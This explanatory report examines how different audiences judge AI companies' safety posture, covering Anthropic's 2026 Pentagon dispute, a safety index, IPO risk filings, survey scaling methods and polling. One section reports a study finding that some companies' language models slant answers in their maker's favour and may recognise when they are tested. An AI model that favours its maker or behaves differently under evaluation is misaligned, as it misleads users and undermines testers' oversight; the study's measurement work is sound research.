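# How the Public, Researchers, Regulators and Critics Judge the Safety of AI Companies

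## The companies, the audiences and what is being judged

In February 2026 the US company Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the American military using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, quotes the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who called the refusal "a beautiful act of integrity and principle", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "to personally control" the armed forces. The American Conservative, a political magazine, made the opposite criticism, that Anthropic seemed to rule out very little, and said Claude already helped military planners draw up target lists for strikes in Iran.

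These critics and admirers were all judging, at least in part, Anthropic's safety posture. A company's safety posture is how cautious or risk-taking it is in what it says, promises and does about the dangers of its systems. Voters, customers, investors, scientists, campaigners, governments and employees all judge the posture of AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Much of their disagreement arises because they are answering different questions, often with very different evidence.

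### The companies

Five companies come up most often.

- Anthropic makes Claude. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had both worked at OpenAI, founded it with colleagues in 2021, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).
- OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
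- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops models of its own.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades these companies along with three Chinese developers (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and a French one (Mistral), nine in all. A panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades for the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

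Anthropic's ownership matters to several of the disputes about it. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The ownership structure may not secure that promise. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI risk, concludes in *Anthropic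 Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the share prospectus, that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, Anthropic's caution depends mostly on its founders.

### Tests, releases and promises

A company trains a model, tests it, and then decides whether to release it, to whom, and with which restrictions. These decisions depend largely on the company's own judgement. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic also runs "trusted access programs", which limit who may use a model, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes. Some risk arises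 before release, because a company's staff can use a model internally first. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess that risk before broad internal use.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if a company worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its framework would name that capability, describe a threshold (a level of performance at which the company treats the danger as real), and list the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. If the threshold is defined in words rather than numbers, the company has room to decide that the model has not reached it. If the framework names no one with the power to stop a release, the safeguards depend on whoever is in charge. The index's reviewers found both problems. They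 asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The three Chinese companies had published no framework.

A pause pledge goes further by committing the company to stop developing or releasing a model if it lacks adequate safeguards. People took such pledges as a sign of seriousness because they are hard to keep when rivals carry on. By mid-2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do.

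In external testing, a company gives outsiders access to a model so they can look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because the company works with a diverse set of outside testers. An independent audit would instead check whether a company followed its own framework, and the institute found that genuinely independent audits were sometimes missing.

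### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about whether an AI company is "safe" may be asking how dangerous AI is, how careful the company is, which policies it supports, or whether anyone should trust it. Knowing the answer to one of these questions helps little in answering the others.

Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cites three findings from American polls. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 60% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. These findings are about AI in general, and a respondent who gave all three answers could still think well or badly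 of Anthropic, or never have heard of it.

The expert panel behind the safety index shows how the first two questions come apart. One of its members, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The panel as a whole gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Yet the same panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, as the Future of Life Institute shows in its summary table. There is nothing inconsistent in this: one can think a technology extremely dangerous and also think that one developer handles it with more care than the others do, while still finding that care insufficient. (The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so Krueger's own mark for Anthropic is unknown.)

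People who call AI dangerous can also mean different dangers. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants government agencies to ban generative AI from controlling weapons because it makes too many mistakes, not because it might outwit people. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), she puts half the blame for the military's misplaced confidence on Anthropic, "for driving the hype". She might well choose "very dangerous" on a survey, the same answer as someone who fears a superhuman AI, even though she considers that fear part of the problem.

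Policy positions are easier to identify, because bills, consultation responses, lobbying and political spending leave a record. But they can differ from what a company does with its models, so its stance on a safety bill doesn't show how well it tests them. They can also differ from a company's stated safety commitments, and the index's reviewers urged both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public-policy positions into line with those commitments.

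Trust is the hardest of the four to judge, since it depends on what someone is relying on the company to do. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that two of three appeal judges sided with the Pentagon in September 2026. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work the contract allowed. The same restrictions can reassure a privacy campaigner and make a general think the company is unreliable. People can also confuse the question of trust with the other questions. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank, in urging the full court not to rehear the case, pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to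 the world. There may be an argument that leads from "this technology is dangerous" to "this supplier is a risk", but it needs several steps beyond the warning itself.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Eight audiences recur in this report: the general public, customers and investors, AI researchers, employees, critics worried about catastrophe, critics worried about present harms, critics of regulation, and lawmakers and regulators. The same person may belong to several.

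Most of the public knows the companies from the news and perhaps from a chatbot. Using a chatbot shows a person whether it is helpful; it gives almost no clue to whether its maker would hold back a dangerous model. Ordinary customers are hardly better placed. After Anthropic's refusal, and OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, Claude overtook ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the Atlantic Council puts the overnight jump in ChatGPT uninstalls at 295%. These users were reacting to news about a contract. (The 295% comes without a base, so it gives little idea of how many people left.)

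A company's prospectus must disclose to investors what could hurt its shareholders. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, against 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company told everyone else little about the risks to them. All three may be right. Companies that go public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and in such a list even human extinction appears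 as a threat to the business. It would therefore be wrong to read the length of the list as a measure of caution.

Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", so it evidently does not expect people to tell companies apart in a crisis.

AI researchers work mainly from published papers, benchmark results, and the model cards in which a company describes a model and its tests. They can also experiment on released models. The safety index adds a survey of the companies, but the answers are self-reported.

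Employees see confidential information, though usually only their employer's. Nolan reports that more than 330 staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, in which they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning that neither acts responsibly, according to The State of AI. Such testimony is valuable but hard to check. Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Many at Anthropic hold its shares, and the index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

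Critics of the industry are usually divided into those who fear a future catastrophe and those who object to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. People who put that chance near zero will see talk of extinction as hype that draws money and attention away from present victims, while those who think it is high will see the focus on present harms as badly incomplete. But the two groups support many of the same policies, and both believe that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Both also depend heavily on published documents and press reports. A lawsuit may give them access to internal records, which US courts can order a company to hand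 over. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

Critics of regulation have the same public evidence and tend to ask who gains from a warning. Some suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. These critics disagree about Anthropic. David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, reposted a message that called the company's troubles a "Hype Tax", while Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute applauded Anthropic for standing up to the government.

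Lawmakers and regulators can sometimes demand information that others can't get. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI companies hand over information about the safety of their models. Anthropic gave the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and announced this at the time, but investors had to wait until October for the public version. Legislators without such powers rely, like most people, on hearings, company documents and the news.

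Several of these roles overlap, which complicates judgement. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling on them to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Google competes with Anthropic and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and then used government powers against it.

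Almost nobody outside the Pentagon knows how it has used Claude. It declined to tell reporters whether it was still using the model in the Iran war, and the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders do not know exactly how it has used Claude. The safety index's reviewers nevertheless criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Anthropic's line in the sand* asks the company to explain how the military used its systems, which seems more useful. Until Anthropic or the Pentagon explains this, the charge that the company is too close to the military rests partly on Anthropic's own general account of its defence work and, for particular operations, almost wholly on press reports.

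## Measuring how extreme a company looks and where it stands

Two people who disagree about whether an AI company is reckless may see the company differently, or they may see it the same way but mean different things by "reckless". Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to find out how voters see parties and candidates, and their tools also work fairly well for AI companies. Finding out where a company actually stands on policy requires different methods, mainly reading bills, consultation responses and lobbying reports.

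### What the usual survey questions capture

Pollsters commonly ask about a company in one of five ways. The wordings below are invented but typical.

| Question | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability: "Is your view of X favourable or unfavourable?" | General liking | Whether the reason is safety, the product, the price or the owner's politics |
| Trust: "How much do you trust X to develop AI responsibly?" | Willingness to rely on the company | Whether any doubt concerns its intentions or its competence |
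| Confidence: "How confident are you that X can keep its systems secure?" | Expected success at a named task | How hard the company tries |
| Doing enough: "Is X doing enough to prevent harm from AI?" | Whether the company meets the respondent's standard | How high that standard is |
| Placement: "Where is X on a scale from 1 (extremely cautious) to 7 (extremely willing to take risks)?" | The safety posture the respondent perceives | Whether the respondent approves |

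Only the placement question is directly about safety posture. Favourability is probably the worst measure of it, because someone who likes Claude's writing and someone who admired Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would give the same answer.

Asking whether a company is "doing enough" seems like a better question, but the answer depends heavily on how dangerous the respondent thinks AI is. Someone who expects catastrophe can say that even the most careful company isn't doing enough. Also, if the only options are yes, no and unsure, respondents who consider the company alarmist have to answer yes, as do those who are satisfied with it. Adding "too much" as an option would separate the two groups.

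People who know nothing about a company may place it in the middle of the scale, so a "don't know" option is worth having. "Cautious" could also describe either what a company says or what it does. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), a survey of American ideology, asked respondents separately whether they agreed with each party's platform and with its actions. A survey about AI companies could likewise use one scale for how a company talks about danger and another for how it tests and releases its models.

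### Two distances

Perceived extremity is how far an observer thinks a company stands from a reference point, either the observer's own position or the midpoint of the scale. The choice of reference point changes the result. Suppose two respondents both place a company at 6 on the 7-point scale above. If one places herself at 7 and the other places himself at 2, the company is 1 point from her and 4 points from him. Measured from the midpoint of 4, it is 2 points away for both.

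The distance between a company's position and the respondent's own is closer to what people mean by "too reckless for me". Distance from the midpoint measures only how strong the company's posture seems, regardless of what the respondent wants. The midpoint, 4, also doesn't necessarily represent the average company or a sensible policy.

Either distance loses its direction if the researcher drops the sign. Companies at 2 and 6 are equally far from the midpoint, but one looks timid and the other rash. Averaging placements before calculating distances does more damage. If half of the respondents place a company at 1 and half at 7, its average placement is 4 and it appears perfectly moderate, although every respondent put it 3 points from the middle. It is therefore safer to calculate each person's distance first and then average, especially for a company like Anthropic, which critics attack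 from both directions.

These sums assume that the steps on the scale are equal. *Hidden Distances* (2026), a study of the online tools that match voters with parties, argues that different voters may perceive different gaps between the same answer options, and that the gaps may even vary from issue to issue. Instructions also affect the answers. *A Political Spectrograph* told respondents to keep the ends of the scale for truly extreme views, to get a finer spread of answers in between. That seems sensible, but the results shouldn't be compared directly with those of a survey that didn't give the instruction.

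Survey respondents also tend to overstate how close they are to parties they like and how far they are from parties they dislike, which is called rationalisation bias. *Capturing Rationalization Bias and Differential Item Functioning* (Bølstad, 2020) treats this bias as separate from differences in how people use the scale. So if people who dislike a company place it far from themselves in a poll, the distance doesn't necessarily explain their dislike, because the dislike may have led them to place it there.

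### Correcting for how people use a scale

A scale-use difference, known technically as differential item functioning, is a difference in survey answers that arises because people use the answer scale differently, not because they see the company differently. Such differences can distort a study's substantive results, sometimes by understating them. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) examined a standard four-question measure and found that correcting for these differences strengthened the relationship between authoritarianism and people's views on policy.

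Since 1968 the American National Election Studies have shown respondents scales with labelled ends, such as "liberal" and "conservative", and asked them to place themselves and political figures, as Poole, Lewis and colleagues, in *Recovering a Basic Space from Issue Scales in R*, describe. Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, worked out how to make such answers comparable. They assumed that each candidate has one true position, that people perceive it with some random error, and that each person then distorts the scale in a regular way when answering. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens’ Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, write the model in this form:

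zᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢθⱼ + eᵢⱼ

With companies in place of candidates, the symbols mean the following.

- zᵢⱼ is the number that respondent i gives to company j.
- θⱼ (theta) is the company's true position, which the model takes to be the same for everyone.
- aᵢ is the respondent's shift, a tendency to place every company higher or lower.
- bᵢ is the respondent's stretch, which spreads the companies out or squeezes them together. If it is negative, the respondent has the order back to front.
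- eᵢⱼ is random error.

The 1977 original applies the shift and the stretch to the reported answer instead of the true position. Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, points out that people who use the method rarely notice this, so it helps to check which version a study used before interpreting its a's and b's.

Here is an invented example. Three respondents place companies X, Y and Z on the 7-point scale, and the true positions are −1, 0 and 1. (The units are arbitrary.)

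| Respondent | X | Y | Z | Shift (a) | Stretch (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | | |

A and B agree on the order of the companies and on their relative spacing, even though A places X at 2 and B places it at 4. Each of B's answers equals 3 plus half of A's, so B uses a smaller and higher part of the scale. C places the companies in the reverse order. Averaging the raw answers makes the three companies look nearly alike, although A and C each place X and Z 4 points apart.

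The correction also changes where the respondents themselves stand. Suppose A, B and C all place themselves at 5. To put them on the same scale as the companies, Hare and colleagues subtract each respondent's shift from the self-placement and divide by the stretch. This puts A at 0.5, halfway between Y and Z, B at 0, the same position as Y, and C at −0.5. Z was 1 point from both A and B in the raw answers, but after the correction it is twice as far from B as from A. This matters for any measure of perceived extremity based on distance from the respondent's own position, because raw distances may not be comparable between respondents.

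In data from the 2012 election study, Hare and colleagues found that voters shifted the scale according to their own politics. Democrats and liberals tended to place everyone too far towards the conservative end, and Republicans and conservatives too far towards the liberal end. They attribute part of this to committed people seeing even their own party as half-hearted. "Moderate" is also a flattering word, so many people place themselves and their own side near the middle and the other side further out. As a result, raw self-placements made the American electorate look less polarised than it was.

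Something similar probably happens with AI companies. Someone who wants to halt frontier AI might place all of them near the reckless end, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary might place all of them near the timid end, even if both agree on which company is the most careful. The label "responsible" may also attract people the way "moderate" does.

The harder case is respondent C. In politics, people who reverse the order of the parties tend to know little about politics, and C may have mixed up the ends of the scale. But C could also have a considered view, for example that X is the most reckless because it builds what it warns about. *The comparative meaning of political space* (Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen, 2023) distinguishes differences that come from measurement from differences in what a position means to people. The basic Aldrich-McKelvey model can't represent differences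 in meaning, because it assumes that everyone perceives the same true positions, an assumption Stephen Jessee emphasises in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* (2020). Applied mechanically to AI companies, the model could treat a well-informed minority as confused. This seems a more serious weakness here than in party politics, where people mostly agree on who is to the left of whom.

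The method also requires respondents to place themselves and the companies on the same scale in the same survey, as Swatton (2022) notes in *Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling*. They have to place at least three companies. With only two, some combination of shift and stretch fits any pair of answers perfectly, so researchers can't recover the true positions from the data. Swatton warns that a popular software package returns numbers anyway. The original procedure discards anyone who leaves a company out, while the version by Hare and colleagues can keep them. A respondent who gives every company a 5 has a stretch of zero, which makes the corrected self-placement impossible to calculate. There may be many such respondents if people can't tell the companies apart, a possibility discussed in the next section.

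All this may gain little if the only aim is to locate the companies. In a simulation by Swatton with 500 respondents and six parties, simple averages matched the true positions almost perfectly. However, he gave every simulated respondent a positive stretch, so nobody answered like C. The gain is likely to be larger for respondents' own positions, and therefore for their distance from a company. Rationalisation bias limits this gain, though, because it distorts the estimates of respondents' positions more than those of parties' positions.

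No published study seems to have applied this kind of scaling to AI companies. Swatton sees no reason to limit the method to political science, and a poll could collect the data by asking respondents to place themselves and then each of, say, five companies. Until someone runs such a poll, claims that the public sees one AI company as more extreme than another will rest on uncorrected answers.

### Vignettes and swapped names

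A measurement needs a standard for comparison. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, gives the example of using public records to check people's answers about whether they voted. No public record shows how reckless a company is, so survey researchers have to supply their own standard.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical cases that respondents rate on the same scale as the real case. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* quotes two from health research. Paul runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, while Mary jogs 4 km twice a week, and neither has any problem moving about. Respondents rate their own difficulty moving about first, then Paul's and Mary's. If people in one country give Mary a higher difficulty rating than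 people in another do, the researcher can adjust their self-ratings accordingly.

A vignette about AI might read: "Company V tests each new model for dangerous abilities. One test gives an unclear result. V releases the model on schedule and repeats the test afterwards." Suppose two respondents both place a real company at 5, but one places V at 5 and the other places V at 3. The first thinks the real company takes about as much risk as V, and the second thinks it takes more. Their ratings of the real company alone would not have shown this difference.

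This works only if people understand the vignette in the same way and judge it by the standard they apply to real companies, and both conditions are hard to meet. A reader who thinks of "dangerous abilities" as help with bioweapons will judge V more harshly than one who thinks of rude answers, so the text needs to specify the danger. But Jessee adds vignettes to the Aldrich-McKelvey model because they make it possible to adjust for differences in how people use the scale without assuming that everyone perceives the real figures identically.

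An experiment can isolate how a company's name affects people's ratings of a statement. The researcher randomly divides people into three groups and shows them all the same statement, such as "We will delay any model that fails our safety tests". The researcher tells one group that it comes from Anthropic, tells another that it comes from OpenAI, and gives the third no name. With enough people in each group, a clear difference between the average ratings must come from the name.

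Whether any such difference is bias depends on the question. If respondents rate how likely the company is to keep the promise, its past behaviour is relevant evidence, so they can reasonably let the name count. The name should matter much less if they rate how strict the promise is. A good experiment would ask both questions about a statement that any of the companies could plausibly have made.

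### When both sides see bias

In a 1985 study, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of Palestinian civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side, and the groups disagreed about how many favourable and unfavourable references they had seen. Researchers now call partisans' tendency to see coverage as biased against their own side the hostile media effect.

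It gives one reason why opposed groups may each see the same newspaper, poll or expert report card as slanted against them. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless and someone who thinks it is alarmist could both be annoyed by the same balanced article about it. The study concerned news coverage, so applying it to a company's own statements is a guess, though a natural one, because a company that publishes a long list of dangers and then releases the model gives each side something to object to.

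The effect also means that attacks from both sides don't show that a source is about right, though this is a popular defence. Opposed partisans would attack a balanced source, but they might also attack one that leans a little or is wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic was criticised both for seeking control over the military and for refusing it too little. These complaints could not show whether the company stood near the middle, which has to be judged by what it did.

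### Coding what companies have supported

To measure a company's policy positions, a researcher can list the relevant bills and consultations and record whether the company supported each one, supported it with changes, stayed neutral, opposed it unless amended, opposed it outright, or took no public position. Each entry should give the date, the document, and whether the company spoke for itself or through a trade association. Two people code the documents separately and compare results. Where they disagree, the coding rules are often too vague.

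The list of bills needs to be fixed before anyone looks at the companies' positions, because a selective list could make almost any company appear to support or oppose regulation. The strictness of each bill also matters. Suppose company P supports a mild disclosure bill and opposes two strict bills on liability, while company Q supports the mild bill and takes no position on the others. P has supported a third of the bills on which it took a position and Q has supported all of them, but Q's score leaves out the two strict bills because it stayed silent on them. Any percentage should therefore appear with the number of positions taken.

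Bills also change, so each version needs its own entry. If a company opposes a bill, wins amendments and then endorses the result, recording only the endorsement leaves out the provisions it got weakened or removed.

A company's political spending is harder to interpret. US federal lobbying reports list amounts, subjects and often bill numbers, but they need not state which side the client took, so heavy spending on a bill shows the client's interest but not its position. Donations to candidates are also ambiguous, because a candidate holds views on many subjects and a donor may care about only one. Some money also passes through groups that do not name their donors. Consultation responses are more informative because a company can explain clause by clause what it wants, but it writes them for a particular audience.

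It is probably best to keep these records in separate columns. Combining them into a single "pro-regulation score" would require deciding how many endorsements a donation cancels, and there is no good way to do that. Subtracting the score from the public's placement of a company on a 7-point scale also wouldn't show how mistaken the public is, because the two have no common unit. Comparing the order of the companies on each is more defensible. If the public ranks a company as the most favourable to regulation but it ranks fourth of five on its record, its image does not match its record.

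### Language models as coders

Reading hundreds of submissions is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested how well this works on the European Commission's consultation about its planned AI Act. Of the 857 submissions from 2020 and 2021, 348 contained both free text and answers to survey questions on safety, rights and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its output). The researchers had Qwen3.5 score each text five times, from 0 to 5 on each of the three subjects, and compared its scores with the survey answers.

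The model's scores had a consistency above 0.99 across the five runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they correlated only weakly with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. For a single submission, the two measures could differ by around 4 points on a 5-point scale.

Part of the reason is that the model's instructions came down to "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while the survey measured how concerned respondents were. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety expressed concern about it, so the model had little basis for separating the mildly worried from the very worried. The result therefore reflects how the instructions were written as much as what language models can do. The study measured levels of worry rather than support for a rule, so it leaves open whether a model can reliably tell that a letter opposes a bill, which looks like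 an easier task.

The mismatch differed between kinds of organisation. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put the text and survey scores on a common standardised scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had a gap of +1.00, meaning that their texts showed much more concern, relative to everyone else's, than their survey answers did. The gap was −0.70 for public authorities, though there were only 15 of them, and −0.15 for NGOs, which is compatible with no gap. One reading is that businesses exaggerate their worries in public, and the researchers mention Anthropic as a prominent case of a company that stresses catastrophic risk while offering its own framework as a model. They rightly don't claim that the gaps prove strategy, because when text scores barely track survey answers, any group that reports unusually low concern in the survey will tend to show a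 positive gap, whether or not its texts exaggerate.

Another worry about using a language model to judge AI companies is that it may favour the one that made it. Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies, using 25 different prompts. Some prompts asked for a summary. Others asked whether the story was accurate, whether to boycott the company, or whether regulators should step in. Other language models then rated how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper preregistered the design, publishing their hypotheses and methods before running the tests.

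Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are generally more positive, so a simple comparison of ratings would mislead. The analysis therefore estimated an average effect for each model, story, prompt and judge, then tested whether a company's models were more favourable to that company than those averages would predict. On the resulting scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable answers about every other company.

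| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The top four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not huge. xAI's figure corresponds to a little over half a point on the judges' 5-point scale, and OpenAI's to about a seventh of a point. A tilt of that size would not be noticeable in a single conversation, but it could add up over millions.

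The results held when Finke and Casper adjusted for whether a story broke after a model's training data ended, which matters because models sometimes treat unfamiliar news as possibly false. A keyword search flagged possible doubts about authenticity in 22% of the Anthropic models' answers on stories about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers on stories about other companies. Some answers from two Claude models also included a disclosure that Anthropic had made the model and advice to be somewhat sceptical, which no other model's answers did. Finke and Casper disclose a few errors in the preregistration, including two scoring guides printed upside down, but none changes which results are significant.

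It is not known why some models favour their makers. A company might train for this deliberately, or it might result by accident from training on material written by employees. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might develop the habit without anyone having trained it in. At each of the four companies whose models showed this bias, the newest model was among the company's least biased. This may mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

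The most useful result for someone coding policy positions comes from a side check, in which Finke and Casper found no sign that models favoured their own makers when rating other models' answers. This is mildly reassuring, because coding a consultation response is more like rating a text against a fixed guide than giving an opinion on a scandal. A slight bias is still possible, since the confidence intervals for some judges extend to about +0.04, as large as the partiality of OpenAI's models in conversation. Finke and Casper advise researchers on politically sensitive topics to use systems from more than one company, or none. Researchers could also hand-code a sample of the documents as a check and remove company names before the model reads them, although frequent mentions of a product such as Claude would still reveal who wrote a submission.

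## How the public tells AI companies apart

Scaling methods can't help much if respondents don't know the companies they are placing. In 2026 most Americans recognised the best-known chatbots, about half recognised Anthropic or Claude, and only about a quarter had an opinion of Anthropic. Most people's views of a particular AI company therefore seem to come from things like its parent brand, its owner or their feelings about AI in general.

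### Recognising a name

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, "Which of the following AI tools or models have you heard of?" Of the respondents, 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Google Gemini, and 51% each of Claude and Grok. Among those who had heard of at least one tool, only 45% had used ChatGPT in the previous 30 days and 9% had used Claude.

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology, reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters by the polling firm YouGov from 13 to 20 March 2026. Respondents were shown a list with ten real companies and asked "Which of the following companies have you heard of?" At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Because some people tick names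 they have never seen, the list also included a fictional company, "Moros". Only 1.8% claimed to know it, so careless ticking probably adds little to the other figures.

Verasight's 51% for Grok is much higher than the 15% for xAI, but Verasight labelled the option "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", so respondents could recognise the product or the owner. Product recognition probably also explains why ChatGPT scores higher than OpenAI. A pollster who asks about the company instead of its chatbot will get answers from fewer people, and probably from different ones.

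Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had stopped at high school. Alvarez and colleagues didn't ask where people had heard of the company. Their fieldwork followed weeks of news about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and that news may have reached Democrats more than Republicans.

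A list of names can't show whether people know how the companies differ. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a different kind of poll, in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April. The interviewers named six companies, mostly with their products, and asked, "Do you have strong feelings, positive or negative, about any of these companies?" Most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic for its limits on military and surveillance uses, while xAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, drew the most negative mentions. An open question makes it hard to fake an opinion, though asking for "strong feelings" may have put off people with mild preferences.

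In June, after the dispute had been in the news for months, Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". More than half (56%) still said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to judge, while 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic.

### Ratings of individual companies

The polling firm Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust brands "to do the right thing". They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" or "don't know / no opinion". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

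| Brand | No opinion | Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Change in net trust over a year | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47% | 38% | 15% | +23 | +6.0 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 44% | 32% | 23% | +9 | −2.2 | 58% |
| Meta AI | 32% | 38% | 30% | +8 | −5.0 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 73% | 17% | 9% | +8 | +1.4 | 65% |
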